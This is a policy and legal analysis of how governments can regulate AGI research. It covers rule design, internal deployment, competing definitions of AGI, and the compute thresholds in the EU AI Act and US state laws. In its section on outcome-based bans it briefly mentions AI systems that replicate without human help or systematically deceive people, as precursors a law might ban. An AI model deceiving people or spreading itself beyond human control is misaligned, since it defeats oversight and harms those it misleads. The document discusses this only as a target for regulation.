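# Regulating artificial general intelligence research: definitions, standards and codes of practice

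## What a rule for AGI research has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Researchers have no agreed test for it, but several companies are trying to build it, and governments have begun to write rules for their most capable systems. Two of the best-known laws are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Legislators have left much of the detail to standards bodies, the drafters of codes of practice, and often the companies themselves.

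Any rule covers certain people and things, requires something of them, and comes with some means of enforcement. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a similar breakdown in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation's Four Core Components* (2012). He counts the rule-maker as a fourth part, because rules come from standards bodies, trade associations and firms that bind their own staff, as well as from legislatures and agencies.

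Coglianese separates a rule's target, meaning who must obey it, from its trigger, meaning what sets off the duty. A clean-air rule may limit the smoke from each chimney or from the factory as a whole. The factory is the target in both cases, but a factory-wide limit lets its owner release more smoke from one chimney if another releases less. A rule on AI research would target the developer. Its trigger could be a single model, a training run, a particular use of a model or the company's total spending, and the choice determines what the developer could rearrange to stay outside the rule.

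A rule can require a means, such as ventilation in a workshop, or a result, such as air with less than a set concentration of a contaminant. It can also require disclosure, or require only that a company write its own plan for dealing with the problem, which leaves the company the most freedom. Rules for advanced AI rely heavily on plans and disclosure, partly because nobody has an equivalent of the concentration limit for AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that developers' safety plans typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the approaches in aviation and nuclear power.

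Penalties range from fines to the loss of a licence. Enforcement can also include rewards, such as approval of a product or exemption from some other duty. A penalty may be fixed, or it may grow with the size of the breach, as an emissions tax does. Someone has to detect a breach before it can be penalised, and that is a large part of the difficulty of enforcing rules on AI research.

### AGI, general-purpose models and frontier models

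Lawmakers have so far mostly regulated general-purpose AI, which already exists, rather than AGI. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess or ranks search results. A model can be general-purpose and still fall far short of AGI. For example, Bengio and colleagues classify AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt it to many problems in biology.

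A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, but a statute's meaning has to stay stable. Several laws therefore base their definitions on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They set a compute threshold above which legal duties begin.

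Compute is a measurable proxy for dangerous capability, much as speed is a proxy for dangerous driving. A speed limit is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases, such as some drivers doing 60 on an empty road at noon, and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones, such as a drunk driver doing 25. Most legal definitions are both to some degree, and a legislature has to decide how much of each it can tolerate.

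### Why research is harder to see than a product

Research here means training models, testing them and using them inside the company that made them. Internal use has drawn the most attention, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give the fullest account of why it is hard to regulate. When a company sells a product, officials can learn about it without the company's help, from customer complaints, tests by outside researchers, news reports and rivals' analyses. When only employees use a model, officials know only what the company tells them about it.

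Internal versions can also be riskier than the ones on sale. Companies often run "helpful-only" models for research, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse. An internal model may also have access to the company's private code or permission to launch training runs. Companies already use AI in their own development and plan to use it for more. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028.

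Product law assumes that a company develops a product and then puts it on the market on a particular day. A model that helps write its successor is in use and under development at the same time, and there may be no launch day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may be able to do much more, though no single change was large enough to report.

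Another problem is that a regulator usually has to show that a company falls under the law before it can demand the documents that would show this. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But officials can only ask developers they know about, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

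In earlier writing on the subject, the lawyer Matthew Scherer feared that small teams scattered across several countries could assemble powerful AI from off-the-shelf parts, with no factory to inspect, according to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He also thought that large corporations or governments would probably do most of the work, and that these would be easier to find. He was right about this second point for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations can spend that much discreetly. The state can therefore find the developers, but it has far more trouble learning what systems they are running. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office and renew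 it every two years. As Kwon and Casper point out, this tells officials which companies are developing frontier models but doesn't give them a list of the systems.

Governments can inspect work earlier, as they do in other industries. American nuclear plants have federal inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial protocols before testing drugs on patients. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a report on the internal use of AI, described governance of that use as apparently absent. Within months, California and New York had both written internal use into their laws, though neither legislature defined the "extensive" use that triggers some of the duties.

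### From principle to licence

Governments and companies have a range of instruments to choose from, and the word "rule" covers all of them loosely.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principle | Governments at a summit, companies, professional bodies | Criticism |
| Company safety framework | The developer itself | Criticism, unless a law obliges the developer to keep to it |
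| Industry code of practice | A trade association or group of companies, sometimes with a government in the room | Loss of standing or membership, unless a law stands behind the code |
| Technical standard | A recognised standards body, through committees of engineers and firms | Lost customers or a lost certificate, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Statute | A legislature, with agencies filling in detail | Fines and court orders |
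| Licence | An agency with powers under a statute | No permission to operate, or the loss of it |

Safety frameworks, the least familiar item, are developers' own published documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The frameworks typically contain if-then commitments. For example, if testing shows that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and restrict access. Each company writes its own framework, so the promised responses vary a lot. At the highest risk level in the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta was to stop development, while NVIDIA was to carry out a detailed assessment and get a committee's approval.

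Technical standards are far older and far more numerous. Coglianese (2022), in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, suggests that private bodies may produce as many standards each year as legislatures and agencies produce laws and regulations. Many are worded exactly like laws. For example, an American fire code written by a private association forbids open flames inside a crop maze, although the code is not legally binding on farmers by itself.

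A code of practice sits between the framework and the standard. It is a written set of good practices that organisations agree to follow. Some codes, but not all, have a legal backstop, meaning a law or regulator that can act when a signatory breaks the code. People use "voluntary code" whether or not there is a backstop, which causes confusion because a company that breaks a code with one risks legal or regulatory action.

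### How a voluntary text becomes binding

The most direct way is for a law to cite the text, which American lawyers call incorporation by reference. An agency issues a regulation that names a private standard without reprinting it, the Office of the Federal Register approves, and the standard becomes law. *When Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law* (Bremer 2022) reports more than 17,000 such incorporations in federal regulations as of January 2018. It gives this figure once for private standards and once for incorporations of every kind, so the number of actual standards may be lower. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), federal law and executive policy generally require agencies to use available consensus standards instead of writing their own.

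Standards bodies own the copyright in their texts and earn part of their income by selling them, so when a law incorporates a standard, a citizen may have to pay to read the law. When Bremer priced the standards named in federal pipeline-safety rules, about two thirds were free to read online, but a full set cost $9,477.85. A more serious concern, which Coglianese raises, is that businesses create standards bodies, control their decisions, and may use that power for their own advantage at the public's expense. A handful of companies employ much of the relevant expertise in frontier AI, so their staff would probably fill the committees that write its standards.

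In ordinary business, standards most often become binding through contracts. A buyer writes into the purchase agreement that the goods must meet a given standard, and a supplier who falls short is in breach. An insurer can get the same effect by refusing cover to anyone who does not comply. Neither method needs legislation, but both need a counterparty with some leverage. A company that runs a model only for its own staff has no customer who could demand that the model meet a standard.

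Courts can give legal effect to a voluntary standard after something has gone wrong. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful people in that trade do. A company that ignored the standard would have to explain why. No official needs to adopt the standard for this to work, but there must be an injured person, a lawsuit and a reasonably settled practice to compare against. Research on new kinds of model may not have a settled practice yet.

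Finally, a regulator can accept the text as proof of compliance. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. It may comply in another way, but then it has to demonstrate compliance itself. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the US, a petition discussed in the Office of the Federal Register's notice *Incorporation by Reference* drew a related distinction between regulations that require a particular standard and regulations that accept it as one of several ways to comply. The second kind lets a company use a better method, but a company with good lawyers may also get a worse one accepted.

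However a standard becomes binding, it becomes harder to update. A standards body can revise a voluntary text whenever its members agree. But an American regulation that incorporates a standard has to name the date and edition, so when a new edition comes out, the regulation still refers to the old one until the agency amends it.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in 1980. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that controlling a technology is difficult in its early stages because "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908, when it would have been easy to change how cars were built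 and used, nobody could have predicted the smog. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life, and this same process makes it hard to change.

Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for general-purpose AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

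Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable, though Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite his dilemma skip them. His remedies included keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that tolerate error, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. He warned against relying on a few very large units that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure, as frontier AI seems to, and favoured many small ones.

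It differs from his car in one useful respect, though. In 1908 nobody knew about the smog, but AI companies already know some of what governments don't know about frontier models, because they test the models and watch their own staff use them. A duty to disclose can help governments learn this early. But companies can't disclose what the technology will do once hundreds of millions of people depend on it, because they don't know that either.

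A government that wants to regulate AGI research has to act on incomplete evidence and will probably have to revise its rules. It is unclear whether lawmakers can define what they are regulating clearly enough for a court to apply the definition, when researchers themselves have no agreed test for AGI. It is also unclear whether codes and standards, which are easier to revise than statutes, can make a frontier developer keep its commitments once doing so becomes expensive.

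## Arguments from law and philosophy: can AGI be defined well enough to regulate?

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave an early and unusually full argument that AGI is too ill-defined to ban, and explained why they thought governments were very unlikely to stop AGI research. They had an interest in that conclusion because they were developing an open-source AGI system, OpenCog, but their reasoning doesn't depend on their motives.

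Goertzel and Pitt believed that narrow AI and AGI differ in kind, but they had no rigorous way to tell a narrow system from a "proto-AGI" one, meaning a system that represents dramatic partial progress towards human-level AI. A government that banned proto-AGI would have to decide how intelligent a search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot could be before the ban applied. About a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop largely to devise such tests, but they reached no definite conclusion. They recommended that evaluators run several rigorous tests in different settings and combine the results by judgement. An earlier workshop, which the US Navy's research office funded, had made even less progress.

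Narrow AI and AGI share components. OpenCog's learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and its developers had built some of them largely for narrow uses. An inspector could not have told from a module's code which purpose it served. A ban broad enough to cover AGI research would therefore also cover a lot of ordinary software.

Finally, that software is too valuable to give up. Goertzel and Pitt thought it absurd to imagine the US government forcing search engines back to the standard of AltaVista in 1997, or limiting the IQ of video game characters. They also doubted that a ban would follow an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that convinces the public that human-level AI is close. By then the advantages would be obvious to every government, and a country that violated the ban would be harder to catch than one that tested a nuclear weapon.

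This is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against other kinds of rule, because the precision a definition needs depends on what the rule does to the people it covers. Banning the wrong program destroys a useful product, while mistakenly requiring a report on one wastes only a few hours of someone's time. The workshop is also weak evidence, since its members wanted a scientific measure of progress towards AGI, and their failure to agree on one doesn't show that a legislature can't write a workable definition.

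### Reviewing research before it happens

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected earlier proposals for regulating AGI research. One, partly Yampolskiy's own, was for review boards like those that vet medical experiments at universities. A board would decide whether a project counted as AGI research and could then supervise it, limit its funding or ban it. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous science and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed proposal was a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If the experts decided there was, states would have to regulate or suspend it.

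As the survey describes them, these plans rely more on people judging a project than on a definition. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted Goertzel and Pitt's point that there is no clear way to say what counts as dangerous AGI, and added that developers who see the rules as a nuisance may follow only the letter of them. They still supported regulation, though they were unsure which form would work best, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes and governments had brought many other technologies under international rules.

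A review board can only review research that it knows about, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) gives four reasons why it might not know enough. AI research can be discreet, with no factory to inspect. It can also be diffuse, with teams scattered across several countries. On one day in April 2015, for example, nine people made nineteen changes to a single open-source machine-learning library, and some of their profiles didn't say where they lived. The research is also discrete, in that people build the components separately, without planning how others will combine them. Lastly, it is opaque, because outsiders may be unable to work out what is going on inside an AI system, whereas mechanics understand how a car's roughly 30,000 parts fit together.

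Scherer's point about separate components is close to Goertzel and Pitt's point about shared ones. Someone who writes a software library can't know whether it will end up in an AGI, so a rule aimed at components would burden either everyone or no one. A sensible rule would apply to the finished system and the company that assembles it, and at the frontier that company is easy to find. Opacity remains the most relevant item on Scherer's list, especially for models that a company uses only internally.

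Scherer didn't think the problem of definition ruled out regulation either. He wrote that finding precise legal definitions for imprecise terms is "hardly a challenge unique to AI". He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability for harm, while makers of uncertified ones would have to pay for any harm their systems caused, even if they had been careful. One merit of this scheme is that the definition matters less, because a developer who wrongly thinks its product isn't AI can still sell it, and pays more only if it causes harm.

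### Six requirements for a legal definition

A lawmaker who does want a definition needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements from European and American law and from good legislative practice:

- It should not be over-inclusive. EU law forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires.
- It should not be under-inclusive, or the rule will fail to achieve its purpose.
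- It should be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it.
- It should be understandable, at least in principle, to people who aren't experts.
- It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with information they typically have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical change.

Precision and understandability are legal requirements. American courts can strike down a statute if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", and the EU has a similar principle of legal certainty.

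Schuett found that existing definitions of AI, let alone AGI, fail the most important of these requirements. Many are so broad that they cover game-playing programs. Others exclude obvious dangers. Definitions that require an AI system to achieve its goals, for instance, leave out a self-driving car that fails to notice pedestrians. He advised lawmakers to drop the word "AI" and name the technical approaches, uses and capabilities that cause the risks they care about.

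His requirements are strict, though. He grades definitions based on capabilities as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and definitions based on uses as under-inclusive. A speed limit would also be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It makes more sense to treat these two requirements as matters of degree and to ask first whether a definition is precise and practicable, because good coverage is no use if officials can't apply the definition.

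Schuett doubted that any definition of AGI's generality would pass, mainly because he expected it to be very vague. He suggested regulating capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This is easier to understand than AGI, but the definition needs more work. It covers a chess program that learns by playing against itself, but arguably not a model that writes the training code for its successor, because the successor is a different model. Careful drafting could probably fix both problems, but no one can say with confidence that it could fix the definitions of AGI itself.

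### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is easy to understand but hard to apply. "Most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid, and the answers would differ. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The measure also shifts as AI improves, because a task may no longer be worth much once a machine does it cheaply.

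The charter's definition would miss some of the systems that worry people most. For example, a model could be excellent at designing pathogens but bad at most other jobs. A regulator would also struggle to apply the definition in time, because the clearest evidence of whether people or AI systems do the economy's work comes after companies have deployed a system widely.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that a definition like this also involves a value judgment, because it treats work that earns no money as less important. They find similar assumptions in other tests, including one that Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. That test is fairly precise, but a lucky trading program might pass it.

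"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets several thresholds for AGI instead of one. At the "competent" level, a general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A law could attach heavier duties to each higher level, which suits a technology that improves gradually.

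Morris's group modeled its AGI scale on the one engineers use for self-driving cars, which Schuett notes American and European policymakers have already adopted. But driving is one activity, and the driving levels depend largely on whether the person or the car is in charge at a given moment. To place a system on the AGI scale, somebody has to choose the tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the group's stated aim was a measurable definition, yet it wanted the tasks to reflect what people value, including things that are hard to measure. They also complain that the group left out physical tasks without explaining why. Until somebody settles the list of tasks, two competent regulators could put the same model at different levels.

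The earlier workshop had the same difficulty. In their 2012 write-up of its results, Sam Adams and colleagues concluded that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible because human intelligence varies so much.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors tried to measure progress towards AGI as a percentage. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Using a standard psychological theory of human abilities, they split this into ten parts, each worth 10%, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

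This is the most precise of the four definitions, and an inspector with access to a model could apply it before release, but it is a poor guide to danger. A model with the abilities of a brilliant but deaf virologist would lose points for hearing and fall short of 100%, however much harm it could do. A developer could deliberately stay below the threshold by leaving out an ability that its customers didn't need. The equal weights are also a choice, since nothing in psychology or law requires speed to count for as much as reasoning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already repeated an old complaint that human intelligence tests define intelligence as whatever they measure. The complaint applies here too, although a regulator might accept that flaw in exchange for a numerical score.

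**The OpenAI–Microsoft contract.** For some years a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI said publicly that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence to use its technology would not cover such a system. Press reports in December 2024 said that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI would arrive once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. This definition does well on precision, one of the criteria on Schuett's list, and an accountant could apply most of it. But a very profitable advertising system might qualify, because the definition has almost nothing to do with intelligence or safety.

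In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI, so Microsoft would lose much less than before if OpenAI declared AGI. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that by June 2026 a rewritten agreement had left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. As the two companies depend less on each other, they have less reason to dispute what counts as AGI.

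The contract is useful evidence because both sides had excellent lawyers and a strong reason to get the definition right. They eventually settled on a panel and made less depend on its verdict. Legislators could do both, but they couldn't copy the original clause, which let the company with the most at stake announce when the rule applied.

### Bans defined by outcome

Some campaigners avoid defining intelligence and ask for a ban on any AI that could cause human extinction. In September 2025 a corporate lawyer objected that such a ban could never take effect in time, because nobody could show that a system was covered until it had caused extinction.

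Taken literally, this goes too far. The law often deals with what could happen, and a driver can lose a licence for dangerous driving without hitting anyone. A ban on AI that "could" cause extinction would in principle work the same way, but it would be hard to prove that a system met that test. Experts who have studied the question for years disagree about whether the risk is large or negligible, so the prosecution and the developer could each call many qualified witnesses. The ban is neither precise nor practicable, and it would fail for those reasons even with plenty of time.

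The same lawyer's better argument was that companies would look for ways around a ban, because they pay people to find out how far they can go without breaking a rule. Multinationals, for example, legally pay far less tax than legislators intended. Governments can tolerate some tax avoidance, but a ban meant to prevent human extinction would fail if companies avoided it 80% of the time. If the penalty is only a fine, they may treat it as a business expense. The lawyer proposed banning specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate without human help or to deceive people systematically, with exact thresholds and penalties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

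The model for this is nuclear arms control, which specifies amounts, though not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to judge how much missing material would matter. The threshold for missiles, the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, comes from an export-control arrangement between supplier countries, which isn't a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but never defines "nuclear weapon".

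The nuclear precedent supports a broad prohibition in the treaty, with exact quantities in the inspectors' working rules. That arrangement worked because governments agreed on what a nuclear weapon was, and because nobody can make one without plutonium or enriched uranium. AI has no known threshold comparable to a critical mass. Training compute is usually proposed as the equivalent of plutonium, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it.

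One reply from people who favour a ban is that a campaign slogan doesn't need the precision of a statute. Americans campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons", and the law that Congress passed in 1994 listed particular models, physical features and magazines that held more than ten rounds. This is a fair defence of the campaigners, but the example also shows how a precise definition can go wrong. Critics complained that many of the listed features were cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

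Another proposal is to reverse the burden of proof and treat every system as AGI unless its developer can verify that it isn't capable enough. An opponent answered that, on this logic, a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon until somebody proves otherwise. But the proposal can still work with simple exemptions. A nuclear weapons law could exempt anything that existed in 1925 or weighs less than a kilogram, because no such object is a nuclear weapon. An AI law could similarly exempt every model released before a certain date and every program that does only one job. This would remove most of the over-inclusiveness with little downside, and only the few new systems that might matter would remain in dispute.

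A lawyer working in Tokyo gave a different reply to the point about tax, saying that Japan's tax authority keeps some of its lines vague on purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. An AI authority could do the same. This would make it harder for lawyers to exploit loopholes, but companies and courts would have to trust officials with a lot of discretion, and a multinational could move its research to a country with more predictable rules.

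### How far vague words can go

Judges every day apply legal terms that nobody can define exactly, such as "reasonable" care. In a reply to Scherer, IEET noted that governments regulate energy, medicine and transport, all somewhat vague categories. It suggested that a legislature should start with a vague and over-inclusive definition of AI and let regulators work out what deserves their attention.

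Schuett had two answers to this kind of argument. He wrote that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that "AI" is an extremely vague term. He also wrote that leaving the definition to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem.

The second answer underrates the benefit of leaving decisions to an official rather than the legislator. A legislator writing in 2026 has to describe systems that nobody has built. An official applying the law in 2028 will have a particular model and its test results to examine, and can correct a bad decision in the next case. The review boards in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were attractive for the same reason.

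It matters who that official is, however. "Reasonable care" works in court because judges have decided thousands of cases about it and jurors know from ordinary life what careful people do. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, few relevant lawsuits and no settled practice. Courts also tend to get involved after the harm. An agency could refine a definition much faster if it had technical staff and the right to see models before release. Without these, it would have to rely on the companies' descriptions of their systems, and would probably narrow a broad definition in the ways the companies preferred.

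American courts also tolerate less vagueness in a law when the punishment is prison than when it is a fine. Supporters of an AGI ban often want criminal penalties because fines don't deter rich companies, but such a ban would need a more exact definition of AGI than one enforced by fines.

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, argues on philosophical grounds that no amount of refinement will make the definition of AGI good enough. Doker calls AGI a "wicked problem", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social problems with no definitive formulation. "Artificial", "general" and "intelligence" each depend on the others for their meaning, and psychologists don't agree on what general intelligence is even in people. Some believe that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities. Doker worries that this leaves the law without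 the clear definitions it needs to establish rights and duties, and recommends rules that governments keep revising.

Doker is probably right that nobody will find a final definition of AGI, but legislators can regulate without one. Rittel and Webber were writing about social planning, and governments routinely legislate on social problems. Parliaments have defined theft without ever agreeing on what causes crime or what would count as solving it. The lesson for AI is the same as Schuett's, that legislators should define the parts a court can recognise and leave the larger concept to philosophers.

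### The line has moved

The first step of Goertzel and Pitt's argument is much weaker now than when they wrote. They pictured many separate products, any of which might gradually become general. Today a single general-purpose model can search the web, answer customers, write software and prove theorems, and the companies that make such models advertise how general they are. An official can easily tell one from a narrow program such as a chess engine. The point about shared components also matters less, since a rule can apply to the finished model and not to the open-source libraries.

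Their point about value has become stronger. In 2012 the useful systems were narrow and people feared AGI, so a good test could have separated the two. Now the useful products are general-purpose models. A ban would have to distinguish one general model from another that is slightly better, and there may be no natural gap between them. The best models of 2026 arguably meet some definitions of AGI and fail others. If a legislature had used the term "AGI" in a statute a few years ago without defining it, the statute's duties might now apply to several companies or to none, depending on the judge.

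AI companies face this problem in their own proposals. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want developers to agree on how intelligent superhuman AI may become and to put protections in place before each increase. Such an agreement needs a scale of intelligence, defined steps on that scale and someone to measure each system against it. It would resemble the IQ limit for video-game characters that Goertzel and Pitt thought too silly to consider.

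The definitional argument therefore holds only against severe rules. Nobody has yet written a definition of AGI that could support a ban or a prison sentence. Duties to report, to test and to admit inspectors can rest on a rough definition of a general-purpose or frontier model, because misclassifying a model would do little harm and the reports would help officials write a better definition later. A legislature that wants a ban now would have to use either a measurable proxy, which might miss the danger, or a panel of experts, whose decisions developers could not predict.

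## How enacted laws define what they cover

The EU AI Act and the American state laws on frontier AI describe a broad class of models and then pick out the most powerful ones, mainly by training compute. Their definitions do not mention AGI or compare models with people. Legislators still had to choose a compute threshold and decide whether the law covers a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

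### Two tiers in the EU

The lower tier of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models. Such a model must show "significant generality", perform many tasks competently, and be able to form part of many other products. Developers can't easily tell from words like "significant" and "competently" whether their models qualify, so the Commission explained how it reads them in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts if it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, which is small by current standards.

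The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that a model above the threshold isn't general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, while a model below it may be if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. The Commission's draft set the threshold at 10^22, and officials raised it tenfold before publication, which suggests that there was no obvious place to set it.

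The upper tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and imposes much heavier duties. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

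Conversely, a developer whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models of the day, so the meaning changes as those models improve, even if the threshold stays the same. The Commission must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. It was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

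Many European companies adapt another developer's model instead of training their own, and the guidelines generally don't treat them as providers. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider, with a developer's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the new provider of an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, while the new provider of a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties of that tier.

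According to a Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the one-third compute threshold is meant to keep firms that make small changes from being "unduly burdened". That makes sense for a furniture company tuning a chatbot to answer questions about its products, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Someone can strip out a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below a third. The Commission could still argue that the change had altered the model's systemic risk, but the company could reply that it had stayed under the Commission's own threshold.

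### The American line

The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order used this figure as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a fuller definition. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The states have kept the general threshold but have no separate one for biology. A model that specialised in designing pathogens, which OpenAI's charter would not cover, would probably fall outside these state laws too, because it would use too little compute and would not be general enough.

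California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that learns from a broad dataset, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

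The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue has little to do with danger. The test is an especially odd fit for AGI research, because a company that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing would have almost no revenue. It would avoid the strictest duties for as long as it did only research.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used the same 10^26 threshold but also required at least $100 million in compute costs. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, if their compute cost at least $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, also matches California's language, as does a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives called the Great American AI Act.

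| Law | Training compute | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | More than 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | The model must be general in fact |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | The Commission can add models, and developers can argue their way out |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | More than 10^26 | $100 million compute cost; distilled models covered from $5 million |
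| New York RAISE Act since March 2026 | More than 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | As in California |
| House draft | More than 10^26 | As in California |

New York made its change mainly for political reasons. The governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes them separately. According to KPMG, the negotiators wanted to align the Act with many of California's provisions.

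In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests another reason for dropping distillation. It infers that legislators added the clause after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed them with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. They then probably realised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful, which a clause about one technique would miss. This is a good criticism of the clause, but it doesn't explain very well why New York now has no such clause at all, since legislators worried about other techniques would have written a broader one.

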